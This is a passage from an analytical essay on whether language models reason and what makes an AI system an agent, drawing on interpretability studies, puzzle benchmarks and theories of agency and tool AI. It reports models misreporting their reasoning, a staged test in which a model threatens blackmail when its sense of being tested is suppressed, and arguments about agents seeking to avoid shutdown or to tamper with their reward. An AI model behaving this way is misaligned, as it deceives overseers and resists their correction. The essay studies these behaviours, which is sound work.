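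Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings.

### What the J-space says about experience

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. It holds that the brain contains many specialised systems that work separately, and that a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared channel that all these systems can read. Anthropic invited two of the theory's developers to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) found many parallels with the brain, including limited capacity and the separation of deliberate from automatic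 processing. They also noted that the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas activity in a language model passes through the layers once for each token, and that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of what happens to it.

If the parallel is good, it would show that models have what philosophers call access consciousness, meaning that some information is available for reasoning, speech and control of behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether there is something it is like to be the model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likewise says that the work doesn't show whether Claude feels anything.

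The commentators disagree about how much this leaves out. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache expect the question about feeling to dissolve once scientists can explain in detail how conscious information is processed. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found in language models, but they remain very uncertain whether models have experiences, because access and experience are distinct concepts.

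When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space while a model described its own stream of consciousness, the description stayed fluent but became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when the model described someone else's feelings on opening a letter from a long-lost friend. So the J-space helps the model write about experience, whoever is having it, which would be true even if the model had no experiences.

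### Whether the written reasoning does the work

A reasoning model's chain of thought can differ from the computation that produces its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind even in simple addition. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the size of the sum along one path and worked out its last digit along another, then combined the two to get 95. The model had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, so when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

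The researchers also compared three cases in which the model wrote out its steps. In the first, it had to find the square root of 0.64, and it did use the square root of 64 to get the answer. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute internally. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers saw no sign of any calculation. In the third, the user suggested a final answer of 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine it had calculated.

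Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the suggested option, the hint had probably influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The models' written reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

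Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) pointed out that a model can use a hint of this kind without writing down any reasoning. They therefore ran harder versions of these tests, in which the model needed several steps to use the hint, and found that the models wrote those steps down. The researchers distinguish a chain of thought that justifies an answer after the fact from one that the model needs to compute the answer.

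Gurnee and colleagues' work on newer models supports that distinction. Suppressing the J-space hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. They plausibly suggest that the text held intermediate results the model would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space. Some written reasoning is therefore part of the process that produces the answer.

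Models still leave some of their reasoning unwritten. Anthropic describes a staged test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive. But the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its unwritten assessment that the situation was staged had been affecting its behavior.

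An inaccurate account of one's reasoning is not evidence that no reasoning took place. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that models have a similar weakness. The hint tests therefore measure how well models report their reasoning, not whether they reason. The booking agent's notes may likewise give an inaccurate account of why it chose a particular hotel.

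### Puzzles that models failed

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, is the best-known evidence against reasoning in these models. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

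Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely past a certain level of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi dropped steeply at around eight discs and was zero by ten. Near the level where they failed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Supplying the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

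A complete solution is a demanding thing to ask for, though. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a flawless solution is then

0.99³¹ ≈ 73% for five discs, 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 8% for eight, and 0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.003% for ten.

A small, constant error rate can produce what looks like a sudden collapse. A person who knew the procedure perfectly would probably also slip somewhere in a thousand moves on paper. But such errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

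Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply with an AI model as co-author. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* objected that models had sometimes stopped because writing out every move would exceed their output limit, and said that they could solve the puzzle with fifteen discs if asked for a short program that prints the moves. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. The point about output limits holds only for the largest towers. At about ten tokens per move, a ten-disc solution takes some 10,000 tokens, far below the 64,000 that Claude was allowed.

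The reply was right in its other objection, that the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible river-crossing puzzles. In these puzzles, pairs of travellers have to cross in a small boart under restrictions on who may be left with whom. No solution exists for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles later in 2025, and their model solved solvable river crossings with more than a hundred pairs. Crossings that large need a bigger boat, which lets the travellers repeat one simple pattern, so the number of travellers is a poor measure of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, their model still began to fail at around eight discs.

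Another team, led by Elliot Meyerson, solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used a small, inexpensive model, asked it for one move at a time, and had several copies vote on each move. They also gave it the strategy, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could find a solution itself. But the result suggests that many of the failures in Apple's test came from errors accumulating over long answers.

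One of Apple's comparisons is harder to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but it failed a solvable river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of the crossing in training. Another possible explanation is that the crossing requires a search for the right move, while the tower can be solved by a fixed procedure. Either way, the result suggests that the model's skill depended heavily on the type of puzzle.

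### New mathematics

Millière and Buckner describe a careful version of scepticism about language models. It grants that models do more than repeat their training text, but holds that they succeed by *interpolation*, which means handling cases close to their training examples, and are unreliable at *extrapolation* to cases further from those examples. If models do well only on cases similar to those they have seen, they should fail on problems nobody has solved.

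Mathematics is a good test, because other people can check a proof and a new result can't be in the training data. But it can be hard to tell whether a result is new. In October 2025, staff at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems from a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The model had done an impressive literature search but hadn't produced the proofs itself. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, explained that it had found existing solutions in papers he didn't know about when he marked the problems as open.

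In February 2026 eleven mathematicians designed a test called First Proof to avoid this. They published ten questions from their own research and kept their answers encrypted for about a week. Google's system Aletheia solved six, according to most of the experts who judged its proofs, though they disagreed about one. OpenAI initially thought its own model had probably solved six, but withdrew its claim to one after other people examined the proof.

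Success of this kind, like the solutions to famous open questions mentioned earlier, cannot be simple recall, because the proofs were new. A defender of interpolation can answer that they combine known techniques and so lie close to earlier proofs. That may be true, but most proofs by human mathematicians also combine known techniques. If "close to the training data" covers any proof that can be assembled from published methods, then interpolation includes much of what people call reasoning, and the sceptic's claim is only about how original the models are.

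A proof also differs from the answer to a multiple-choice question because each step has to follow from the earlier ones. A system that worked only by association could produce a paragraph that sounds like mathematics, as OpenAI's withdrawn proof presumably did, but it is much harder to see how it could produce long arguments that hold up when specialists check them. The best explanation is that something in the process is sensitive to whether one step follows from another. That could include generating many attempts and discarding the bad ones, so the credit may belong to the whole system rather than to the model alone.

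### Reasoning by definition

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Bertram Højer (2025) argues that it is a mistake to call what language models do reasoning. Most of the definitions he collects, from dictionaries and from research on language models, describe reasoning as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way, which he argues language models don't do. He describes a model as a *Markov kernel*, a function from a text to the probabilities of its continuations. Nothing in training forces this function to follow logical rules, so any logic it shows comes from regularities in the data.

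He proposes two ways to measure how closely a model approximates logic. If a change to the text preserves its logical content, such as swapping one name for another throughout, the probabilities should shift by no more than a small amount ε. And if a conclusion y follows from x by a rule r, the model should nearly always supply it:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

The model is more consistent when ε and δ are smaller. Højer suggests calling what models do "inference" instead of reasoning. He means inference in the statistical sense of generalising from data, which is roughly prediction, not the sense in which one thought serves as a reason for another.

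The measurements would be useful, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the description. A program that proves theorems by strict rules is also a function from texts to continuations, and it assigns all the probability to one continuation. The description doesn't specify how a system gets from x to its probabilities, which the experiments with Texas and the spider investigated. People who claim that models only predict words make the same mistake, which Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy".

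If reasoning required guaranteed consistency, people would not qualify either. Højer cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked volunteers in 1981 to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22 per cent when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. In Højer's terms their ε was large, yet they were presumably reasoning about the choice.

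### Which findings bear on inference

The experiments that altered a model's internal states are the most relevant to inference, because they tested how one state leads to the next. The logic problems provide the strongest evidence, since the rules were in the prompt, and the experiments with rhymes and swapped countries add to it. If inference can grow out of association, as Buckner's theory holds, this evidence is probably enough to say that models sometimes infer. On the rule-based theory, the evidence is promising but incomplete, because nobody has shown that, in general, the structure of a model's representations drives each step. Boghossian holds that inference requires a thinker to *take* one thing to support another, which none of these experiments tested.

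Apple's puzzles and First Proof measured performance. The failures show that a model can be unreliable at a task it partly understands, and recall is a poor explanation for the proofs. The hint tests and the descriptions of inner experience concern how models report on themselves, so they are not evidence for or against inference. Højer's argument is about which word to use.

The booking agent most likely does some thinking, including some inference, when it works out that a late meeting rules out an early flight. Whether it could also come to want something is a separate question. A person set the task for the rhymes, the puzzles and the proofs.

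## What makes something an agent and not a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a tool differs from an agent in what it does with its results. A route planner and a booking agent, for example, might both score two hundred ways of getting to Lisbon by price and arrival time. The planner then shows the traveller a list, whereas the agent pays for the best option.

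Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute, which hoped to build a very powerful AI with carefully chosen goals. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces this part of his critique. His main example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky thinks the software has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to make the driver take a particular route.

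He describes the two kinds of program roughly like this:

- **Tool:** (1) Work out which action A gives the highest value of P, using the data D. (2) Show the user A, its likely results and the other actions that scored well.
- **Agent:** (1) Work out which action A gives the highest value of P, using the data D. (2) Do A.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose either version of the second. Watson, IBM's question-answering system, spoke its answers when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top candidates and their scores instead. Karnofsky considers it a category error to say the tool version wants anything, because neither of its steps instructs it to make P high.

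Both programs do the same calculation in Step 1, so the tool thinks as much as the agent does. If that calculation isn't thinking, the agent acts without thinking. One reader replied to the post with an example of acting without much thought, a script that checks whether servers are running and sends an email under certain conditions.

Tools and agents are harder to tell apart than the two lists suggest. A program may have to gather data to score its options well, and gathering data is an action. Karnofsky answers that a tool treats its data set D as fixed, or adds to it only through a few simple actions that people have approved in advance. A route planner that downloads traffic reports is therefore still a tool, but under this definition the difference between tools and agents depends partly on how many actions people have approved.

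Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents is also hard to apply to language models, because no line of code marks where a model stops calculating and starts acting. The software around the model does the acting, so the model alone is neither a tool nor an agent, and the distinction has to be applied to the model and its software together.

### Predicting a system by its goals

Karnofsky looked at how a program is built, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how an observer can best predict what a system will do. An observer taking the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and the system's material make-up. One taking the *design stance* relies on what the system is built to do. One taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do.

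Suppose the booking agent finds a flight for 380 euros that lands on Tuesday at eleven. It is much easier to predict its next move by assuming that it wants to get the traveller to Lisbon by noon for under 400 euros than by multiplying billions of weights. On that assumption, we would expect it to buy the ticket.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses Dennett's examples of a falling stone and a thermostat. An observer could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The thermostat is the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance works at all. "If the room is too cold, start heating" and "it tries to keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions, so neither has a clear advantage.

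The third example, from Orseau and colleagues, is the policy network of AlphaGo, the program DeepMind built to play the board game go. The network proposes a move directly from the position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at go" takes six words. We can therefore have very strong reason to take the intentional stance toward a system even if it only reacts.

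### Devices and agents in a grid

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the best description of it says which outputs follow which inputs, and an *agent* if the best description says what it is trying to achieve. An observer who starts with even odds and watches the system for a while should believe that it is an agent with probability

P(agent) = Mg / (Mg + Md)

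Mg is the probability that the agent descriptions gave to the system's actual moves, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. Md is the corresponding probability for the device descriptions. Whichever kind of description predicted the moves better gets the higher probability.

They tested the formula on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to what is in the square ahead and to its own last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion fixed rules of behaviour. An agent wants one of the four balloons, knows the map and takes a shortest path to the balloon, except when it makes an error. The observer starts with no opinion on how reliable either kind of system is.

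To see how the formula works, suppose the triangle takes ten steps straight up to the red balloon. At every step, only one move is best for reaching that balloon, and it leads away from the other three, so the goals of reaching those explain almost nothing. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a device would be in the same situation throughout.

On the agent description, the chance that the goal is the red balloon is 1/4. Given that goal, the observer expects the best move with probability 1/2 at the first step, since she doesn't yet know how reliable the agent is. Her confidence then rises to 2/3, 3/4 and eventually 10/11 as the triangle keeps getting it right. These ten fractions multiply to 1/11, so

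Mg ≈ 1/4 × 1/11 ≈ 0.023

On the device description, any of the four moves could be the habitual one. The observer expects "up" with probability 1/4 at first, then 2/5, then 3/6, and finally 10/13, so

Md = 3! × 10! / 13! ≈ 0.0035

P(agent) ≈ 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.0035) ≈ 0.87

Now suppose a second observer thinks the triangle might have any of forty goals, of which only the red balloon fits. Mg falls to 1/40 × 1/11, or about 0.0023, and P(agent) falls to about 0.39. Both observers have seen the same ten moves, but the first should call the triangle an agent and the second should call it a device. More evidence can offset the larger number of possible goals. Three more straight steps would raise the second observer's P(agent) to 0.5, and a straight run of twenty steps would raise it to about 0.68.

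Orseau and colleagues applied their method to six walks. It classified a triangle that went directly to the magenta balloon as an agent, at odds of more than 900 to 1. It also classified a triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to get to and a simple reactive rule would have explained the walk poorly. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device.

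They also classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although they admit that an onlooker might say it wanted to avoid walls. The result isn't surprising, since their agent descriptions allowed only the four balloons as goals, not avoiding walls.

In another walk, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have called it a device. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent description became far more probable. They also had a triangle choose 100 moves at random, and the formula gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. The formula only compares the two descriptions, so it can give a high probability to one that predicts poorly. In this case, giving each direction a one-in-four chance predicted the moves better than either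 description did.

### Whether the system would act differently

The triangle that moved straight to the red balloon may have been heading for it, or it may always move up. Ten steps in one direction fit both explanations, but an experimenter could test them by moving the balloon and trying again.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on this kind of experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of choosing if its actions affected the world differently. In one of its examples, a company that sets prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

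Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter can then change the world and let the mouse learn about the change over many trials. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that wants it should choose left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, it should also choose left, in order to end up on the right. A mouse that makes both adjustments is choosing its direction because of where it leads.

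Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' formula could wrongly classify a rock as an agent if the rock happened to fit a pipe exactly and blocked the water. The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, but the formula depends only on what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the formula reveals little about a system that makes a single choice between two options, since no description of its goal could be much shorter than a description of the choice.

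Under the causal definition, a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to the consequences of actions, but the finished program usually doesn't, because nobody is adjusting it any more.

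A language model's weights also stay fixed while people use it, but its behaviour can change in response to what it reads. If the airline's website announced that the "reserve" button now charges the card immediately, a booking agent that read the notice might well wait for the traveller's approval before pressing it. The agent would then meet the definition without any retraining. Researchers would need to test whether a particular model does this reliably, and the result could depend on the kind of change.

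Kenton and colleagues use their method to look for influence that a system's designers may have overlooked. For example, a program might recommend articles after learning from past users which ones people will click. To stop it from steering users' opinions, an engineer might have it maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But if engineers built that model from data on how people responded to earlier recommendations, a change in how articles shift opinions would change the model, and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people. Kenton and colleagues see this as a sign that it influences people in a goal-directed way, although nobody gave it the goal of changing their opinions.

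### Intelligence, goals and affordances

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and divides it into three components. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it, *goal-directedness* is a drive towards some outcomes over others, and *affordances* are the actions open to the system. On this account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be very intelligent and want many things but has no affordances.

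They define goal-directedness more precisely as preferring one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program has such a preference because it favours winning over losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no such preference if it learned only to estimate how likely each label is. It would have a slight one if its developers made it count mistakes about cats twice as heavily.

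Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. A base model trained only to imitate the distribution of human text prefers no outcome in the world, so they say it isn't goal-directed. Training it to be a chatbot typically gives it goals. Even without that training, an engineer can use the base model in a goal-directed way by writing a goal into its input at every step and carrying out what the model writes, because it will continue the text roughly as a person with that goal would.

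They claim that a machine needs all three components to escape human control in the ways they fear, and that removing any one would prevent most such cases. They propose building an AI that is highly intelligent but has no goals and few affordances. The next section covers whether such a machine would remain a tool. Their definition is useful because it separates properties that the word "agent" combines. Giving the booking agent access to the traveller's savings, for example, increases only its affordances.

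### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

A model's intelligence and affordances are fairly easy to examine, at least roughly, by setting it problems and reading the list of commands it is allowed to use. But Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with a method that Matt MacDermott and colleagues published in 2024, which scores a system by how well its choices fit the hypothesis that it is pursuing a particular goal. They then imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it looks the same as one just wandering about. MacDermott's method gives a score of zero here, but it would do so whatever the mouse did, so the score isn't evidence that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

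This is a good reason to distrust a score from a badly chosen test, but the experimenter can fix the test by putting the cheese back. Watching an accountant in a job where she never handles money wouldn't show whether she is honest, but that doesn't mean her honesty depends on who is watching. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) that first estimates what a system can do and then checks how much of that ability it uses on a task. They grant that this could help to distinguish a system that doesn't want something from one that can't get it.

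Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and the same run through the maze fits all three. An experimenter could swap the cheese for another kind or feed the mouse beforehand, but there would always be a finer distinction to test. This often doesn't matter. If the booking agent spent the traveller's savings on a hotel suite, she would hardly care whether it had wanted the best hotel or the hotel with the best reviews. The difference would matter a great deal to an engineer predicting what the agent will do next, because the two goals could lead to different choices in another city.

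Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the maze. If the two compete, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and one might walk away from the cheese as a bluff. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching many agents interact in realistic simulations instead. That seems sensible, though anyone describing the simulation will probably still talk about what each agent was trying to get.

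Another approach is to look for goals inside the system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) generated 10,000 tiny artificial worlds, each with ten states and four possible actions. They computed a nearly ideal way of collecting rewards for half of the worlds, used random behaviour for the rest, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The behaviour it rated as more goal-directed tended to avoid standing still and to keep more places within reach. They also tried to tell from the internal activity of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, whether its extra training had rewarded it for every word in a text or for only one. Their classifier could do this to some extent, even on a new set of mathematics problems. But it is far from clear that this difference in training has much to do with having goals.

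Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used another program to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The weights determine everything a network does, so running one of these networks on examples from both tasks should normally reveal which task it had learned. The program just couldn't extract that information from a raw list of numbers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches. It alters a language-model agent's surroundings and compares its actions with the best possible ones, and it also examines the agent's internal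 representations.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that any such measurement depends on the observer's assumptions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agency as a whole in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. To decide whether a thermostat is an agent, an observer has to settle where the thermostat ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. Abel and colleagues call this set of choices a *reference frame*. Without some rule about meaningful goals, an observer could attribute a goal even to a rock, such as convincing everyone that it is a rock. Kenton and colleagues also accept that their method can give different answers depending on which variables a researcher includes.

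But something that depends on a frame can still be measured objectively. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at walking pace relative to the train and much faster relative to the ground, and both speeds are measurable. The two observers of the triangle disagreed because one allowed for four goals and the other for forty. Each could check the other's arithmetic, and if the triangle's walk were long enough, they would agree. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept measurement as a way to show how well a model fits a system, and they want researchers to state their assumptions.

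Some facts also don't depend on the frame. Whether the traveller's savings are gone is one of them.

### Four machines under four definitions

The four definitions differ on which of these count as agents: a thermostat, a chess engine, a chatbot and a coding agent (one that edits files, runs the program and tries again until it works).

| System | Does it carry out the action it calculates? | Does treating it as an agent predict it better? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Intelligence, goals and affordances |
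|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | It acts, but hardly calculates | Borderline | No, unless its designers count as part of it | Almost no intelligence, one simple goal, one switch |
| Chess engine | Only if it makes the moves itself instead of suggesting them | Yes | Yes if it searches ahead using updated rules; no if it is a fixed network that knows only the old ones | Great skill in one game, a clear goal, moves on a board |
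| Chatbot | No, it shows text to a person | Often | Plausibly, if someone tells it about the change | Broad intelligence, goals from later training, few affordances |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Plausibly, if it can see the new results | Broad intelligence, a goal from its user, many affordances |

Of the four, only the coding agent plausibly counts as an agent under every definition. Connecting the chess engine to a robot arm would change its classification in the first column, even though it would play chess the same way.

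### Whether agency requires thought

None of these four definitions requires a system to move from one contentful state to another. Karnofsky's agent only has to execute the result of a calculation. The intentional stance uses the words "belief" and "desire", but an observer can apply it to anything whose behaviour it helps predict. For example, chess *endgame tablebases* store perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. A program that looks up its moves in one is about as thoughtless as Block's conversation machine, but an observer can predict its play very well by assuming that it wants to win.

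The causal definition would exclude that program, because a stored table doesn't change when the rules do. It would include a company, though few people believe a company has thoughts beyond those of its staff. Bengio and colleagues come closest to requiring thought, since their first component includes reasoning. But they allow reasoning to be implicit, as in a network trained to make good predictions, and they say a chess network that proposes a move instantly is planning implicitly. By that standard, a system can reason without having a series of thoughts.

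Some definitions are stricter. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) criticizes the standard theory of agency for depending on mental states, because AI systems can behave like agents whether or not they have them. It contrasts the theory with criteria that Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004, which require only that a system interacts with its environment, works without direct outside control and learns from experience. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency in machines than people apply to humans. Margaryan's definition, which requires forethought and self-examination, is one of the strict ones.

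We could use the word "agent" only for things that think. All agents would then think by definition, but the traveller would learn nothing about her savings from that definition.

The looser definitions also leave out whose goal a system is pursuing. The chess engine's goal came from its programmers and the coding agent's from its user. P1, the premise that an unthinking machine serves only its users' aims, could therefore still be true of every unthinking agent described here, except possibly the program that recommends articles. Someone who accepts the argument from life would add that none of these goals belongs to the machine.

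Thought doesn't seem to guarantee goals either. Abel and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand whether intelligence requires agency or agency requires intelligence. A base model, for example, may already be able to draw some of the inferences that researchers have traced inside language models, but if Bengio and colleagues are right, it has no preference among outcomes. P2 is only the claim that a thinking machine *can* form aims, so one example of thought without aims doesn't refute it. But anyone defending P2 now has to explain how thinking would lead such a model to form aims.

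## Whether a machine that thinks can remain a tool

Planning is the most obvious way that thinking can give a machine aims, because a planner sets goals that nobody gave it. The booking agent needs a ticket to get the traveller to Lisbon by Tuesday noon, and it needs a working card to buy one. Keeping its access to the card therefore becomes one of its goals, though the traveller never mentioned it. If she wrote on Monday that she might cancel the card, an agent that considered only the trip would have a reason to buy the ticket first.

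### Goals that nobody stated

A goal is *instrumental* if a planner adopts it to reach another goal, and *final* if the planner pursues it for its own sake. Bengio and colleagues illustrate an instrumental goal with a blogger who sets out to write an insightful post to gain subscribers.

Some instrumental goals help with nearly every final aim, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Staying switched on is the standard example. Suppose that an agent keeps running with probability s, that it reaches its goal with probability q if it keeps running, and that the goal comes about anyway with probability r if someone switches the agent off. Then

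P(goal) = sq + (1 − s)r = r + s(q − r)

If q is larger than r, anything that raises s, the agent's chance of staying on, makes success more likely. Suppose q is 95 per cent and r is 25 per cent, which is above zero because the traveller might book the flight herself. Raising s from 80 to 100 per cent then raises the chance of success from 81 to 95 per cent. Nothing in the formula is specific to flights, so the same reasoning applies to an agent whose goal is to cure malaria or win at chess. Money, information and access to computers similarly help with most goals.

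This shows only that such goals would be useful. To act on them, the agent also has to notice that someone might switch it off, have a way to prevent it, and expect the effort to be worthwhile. Its instructions can also affect whether resisting is worthwhile. If the traveller asks it to book the flight unless she tells it to stop, stopping when told counts as success. Bengio and colleagues doubt that instructions can solve the whole problem. They argue that nobody can list everything people would object to, and that an agent whose main goal conflicts with a safety rule has a reason to look for loopholes.

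New final aims can arise from training instead of from an agent's reasoning. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. Nobody had intended the agent to have that aim. Training had produced it because, until the coin moved, aiming for the coin and aiming for the end of the level had led to the same behaviour.

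Bengio and colleagues also compare a machine trained by reward to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. The grown bear realises that it can just take the fish. A machine might likewise work out that its reward is a number stored in a computer, and that changing the number would get it more reward than doing what people ask. It would then have a reason to stop people from changing the number back. In this story, reasoning leads the machine away from the aim people intended, but only because the machine already cared about reward. The agent in the game seems to have learned to head for a place instead, so we can't assume that training by reward makes a machine care about the reward itself.

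An instrumental goal is enough to satisfy P2, the premise that a thinking machine can form aims or plans of its own. An agent that secretly kept the traveller's card active would be steering towards something she rejects, even if it had no new final aim. But a machine gets instrumental goals from planning only if it already has an aim for them to serve. P2 is therefore a threat mainly if people can't build a powerful thinker without giving it an aim, a question researchers have debated for more than a decade under the name "tool AI".

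### The dispute over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky hoped that people could build machines that think without pursuing goals. He expected very capable AI to work like Google Maps by default, as nearly all the software he knew did. In a passage quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he added that such a tool might help so much in designing safe agents that earlier theories of the problem would become irrelevant.

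Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, replied in 2012. He argued that it is easy to say in English that a machine should only make suggestions, but very hard to write a program that does this. The program would have to do several things that Karnofsky had taken for granted: work out what the user wants, predict the results of possible actions, find a good plan without checking every possibility and explain the plan to the user.

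Explaining the plan may be the hardest part to make safe. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, its full reason was a search through an enormous number of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might be unable to check its reasons even if they had all of them. Designers could make the tool prefer explanations that users understand and accept, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he is certain to die of it soon, because it predicts that he will despair and end his life, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

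That example works only if the machine scores its answer by what happens after the patient reads it. Karnofsky's tool scores actions and then displays the scores, so nothing in its scoring favors a misleading answer. But when plans become too complicated to display in full, the tool has to leave things out, and its designers need a rule for choosing what. Yudkowsky claimed that building a safe planning tool would take the same expertise as building a safe agent, and his examples support that. He didn't claim that such a tool was impossible, or even that it was a bad choice.

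He also denied that software normally waits for approval. A computer moves data in memory without asking its user, and a car corrects a skid without asking the driver. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with.

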